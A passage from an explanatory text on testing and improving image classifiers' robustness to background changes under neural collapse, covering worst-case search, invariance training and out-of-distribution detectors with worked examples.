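Testing random pairs gives an estimate of how often a change of background matters, but it can miss rare failures. Random noise likewise missed the failures that Su and colleagues found by attacking collapsed networks. A worst-case search looks for the background that most reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The difference between the average and worst cases can be large even with few options to search. For the baseline X-ray classifier, the average loss was 0.594 over the 16 versions but 1.852 on each patient's worst version.

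Panahi and colleagues estimate how far such a search would have to go. For two classes, they divide the score gap by the product of the length of the weight difference and the largest factor by which the encoder amplifies a small input change in the direction the readout uses. With a gap of 3, a weight difference of length 2 and an amplification of 5, the estimate is 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3. The estimate treats the encoder as linear near the image, so the true boundary may be closer. It also covers all changes to the input, including changes to the cow itself.

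When testing is expensive, the developer can start with the images most likely to fail. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) save copies of a classifier during training and choose 30 of them by how evenly their readout weights are spaced. They prioritize images whose predicted probabilities vary across these copies and whose two most likely classes are close in the final network. Across several datasets, their method scored 1.5% to 16.6% higher than competing methods on a measure of how early errors are found.

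The method is only loosely connected to collapse, because the saved copies come from the last 90% of training and many may predate collapse. It requires these copies, which the user of a downloaded encoder may not have. The method also finds errors of any kind, not only those caused by the background. A developer who tests the riskiest images first cannot use the 300-pair calculation, because it assumes a random sample.

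Finding a failure is conclusive for that input, but a search can miss failures if it uses the wrong method or stops too soon.

### Training for invariance

If the tests show that the background changes the answer, the simplest remedy is to vary the background more during training. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) compares such remedies for networks that outline and name objects. It counts how often a changed context makes the network give an object the wrong name while still outlining it correctly. These errors were more common when context and object were strongly linked in training than when the data were balanced.

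The study also tried CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Both often reduced swaps for images at low or medium risk, but in most settings many swaps remained among the images at highest risk. A better average can therefore hide failures that the training did not fix.

Consistency training uses pairs directly, by adding a penalty when two versions of an input get different outputs or features. *Invariance Pair Guidance* uses its generated pairs in this spirit, to correct the network's updates during training. The linear model from the discussion of spurious features shows why good pairs help. There, a is the predictor's slope along the signal and b its slope along the nuisance. If the pairs differ only in the nuisance, the network minimises

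(1 − a)² + (ρ − b)² + λb²

The minimum is at a = 1 and b = ρ/(1 + λ). With ρ = 0.2 and λ = 9, the nuisance slope b falls from 0.2 to 0.02, while the signal slope a stays at 1. Adding random noise to every input would have reduced both slopes tenfold. However, if the edits also alter the animal, the penalty reduces the network's reliance on the animal too.

A penalty on the distance between features can also fail because training can lower it by shrinking the features and enlarging the readout's weights, without changing any answer. Penalising differences in the output avoids this but lets the features keep varying, as they did in the networks that Su and colleagues trained with TRADES. Even a successful feature penalty does not guarantee better answers, as Rajput's image experiment showed.

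Panahi and colleagues penalise the ratio of the encoder's sensitivity in directions that the readout ignores to its sensitivity in the direction that the readout uses. Because the penalty is a ratio, shrinking all the features does not lower it. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, ordinary training left 19.2% of the test points with features more sensitive than those at the nearest point on the decision boundary. Training with the penalty and related terms reduced this to 0.12%, with almost the same accuracy. This should make an encoder safer to use with a new readout. But the penalty does not target a specific detail, and it would not remove a spurious feature that the current readout uses.

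### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

These tests cover only the inputs the developer tried, so a deployed system may also need a way to flag unfamiliar ones. Under neural collapse, the features of a familiar image should lie near one class mean and about equally far from all the others. The system could flag images whose features don't fit this pattern.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, measure the distance from an image's features to each class mean, counting a shift as larger in directions where the features of a class usually vary little. Their score increases when the smallest distance is short and when the distances vary a lot across classes. At full collapse, if K is the ordinary distance between any two of the C class means, the variance of an image's squared distances to the means is

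(C − 1)K⁴/C²

With ten classes and K² = 2, that is 0.36. It would be zero for an image equally far from every mean.

They tested the score on three networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. Mahalanobis++ is the same detector without the variance term.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed by Mahalanobis++ | Missed by MahaVar |
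|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (similar to ImageNet) | 78.45% | 75.87% |
| NINCO (similar to ImageNet) | 61.95% | 59.03% |
| iNaturalist | 22.22% | 16.12% |
| Textures | 35.26% | 35.83% |
| OpenImage-O | 39.24% | 36.83% |

The variance term usually helps a little, but the detector still misses three quarters of the hardest images. Used alone, the variance ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one only 59.91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The term helped least in a network with 768 features, which is too few for the means of ImageNet's thousand classes to form a simplex.

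Collapse can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) treats collapsed features as a weakness of LogitNorm, an earlier training method for detecting such inputs, and modifies the method to prevent collapse. If the encoder maps a goat exactly to the mean of the cow features, no detector that uses only those features can tell the goat from a typical cow.

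Detectors of this kind can flag details that have no effect on the answer. Suppose an encoder stores grass and sand backgrounds as ±0.001 along one direction, and a snowy background as 0.01. The squared shift divided by the usual variance is 0.01²/0.001² = 100 for snow, compared with 1 for grass or sand. The detector would probably flag a cow in snow, although a readout that ignores this direction would still classify it correctly.

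The opposite error is more serious. In the earlier example, where the encoder combined an unreliable animal shape with a spurious background, a cow-shaped animal on sand had a feature value of −0.75. So did 9.5% of the training camels, those on sand whose visible shape resembled a cow. The encoder misclassified the cow as a camel, and a detector that uses this feature has no basis for flagging it.
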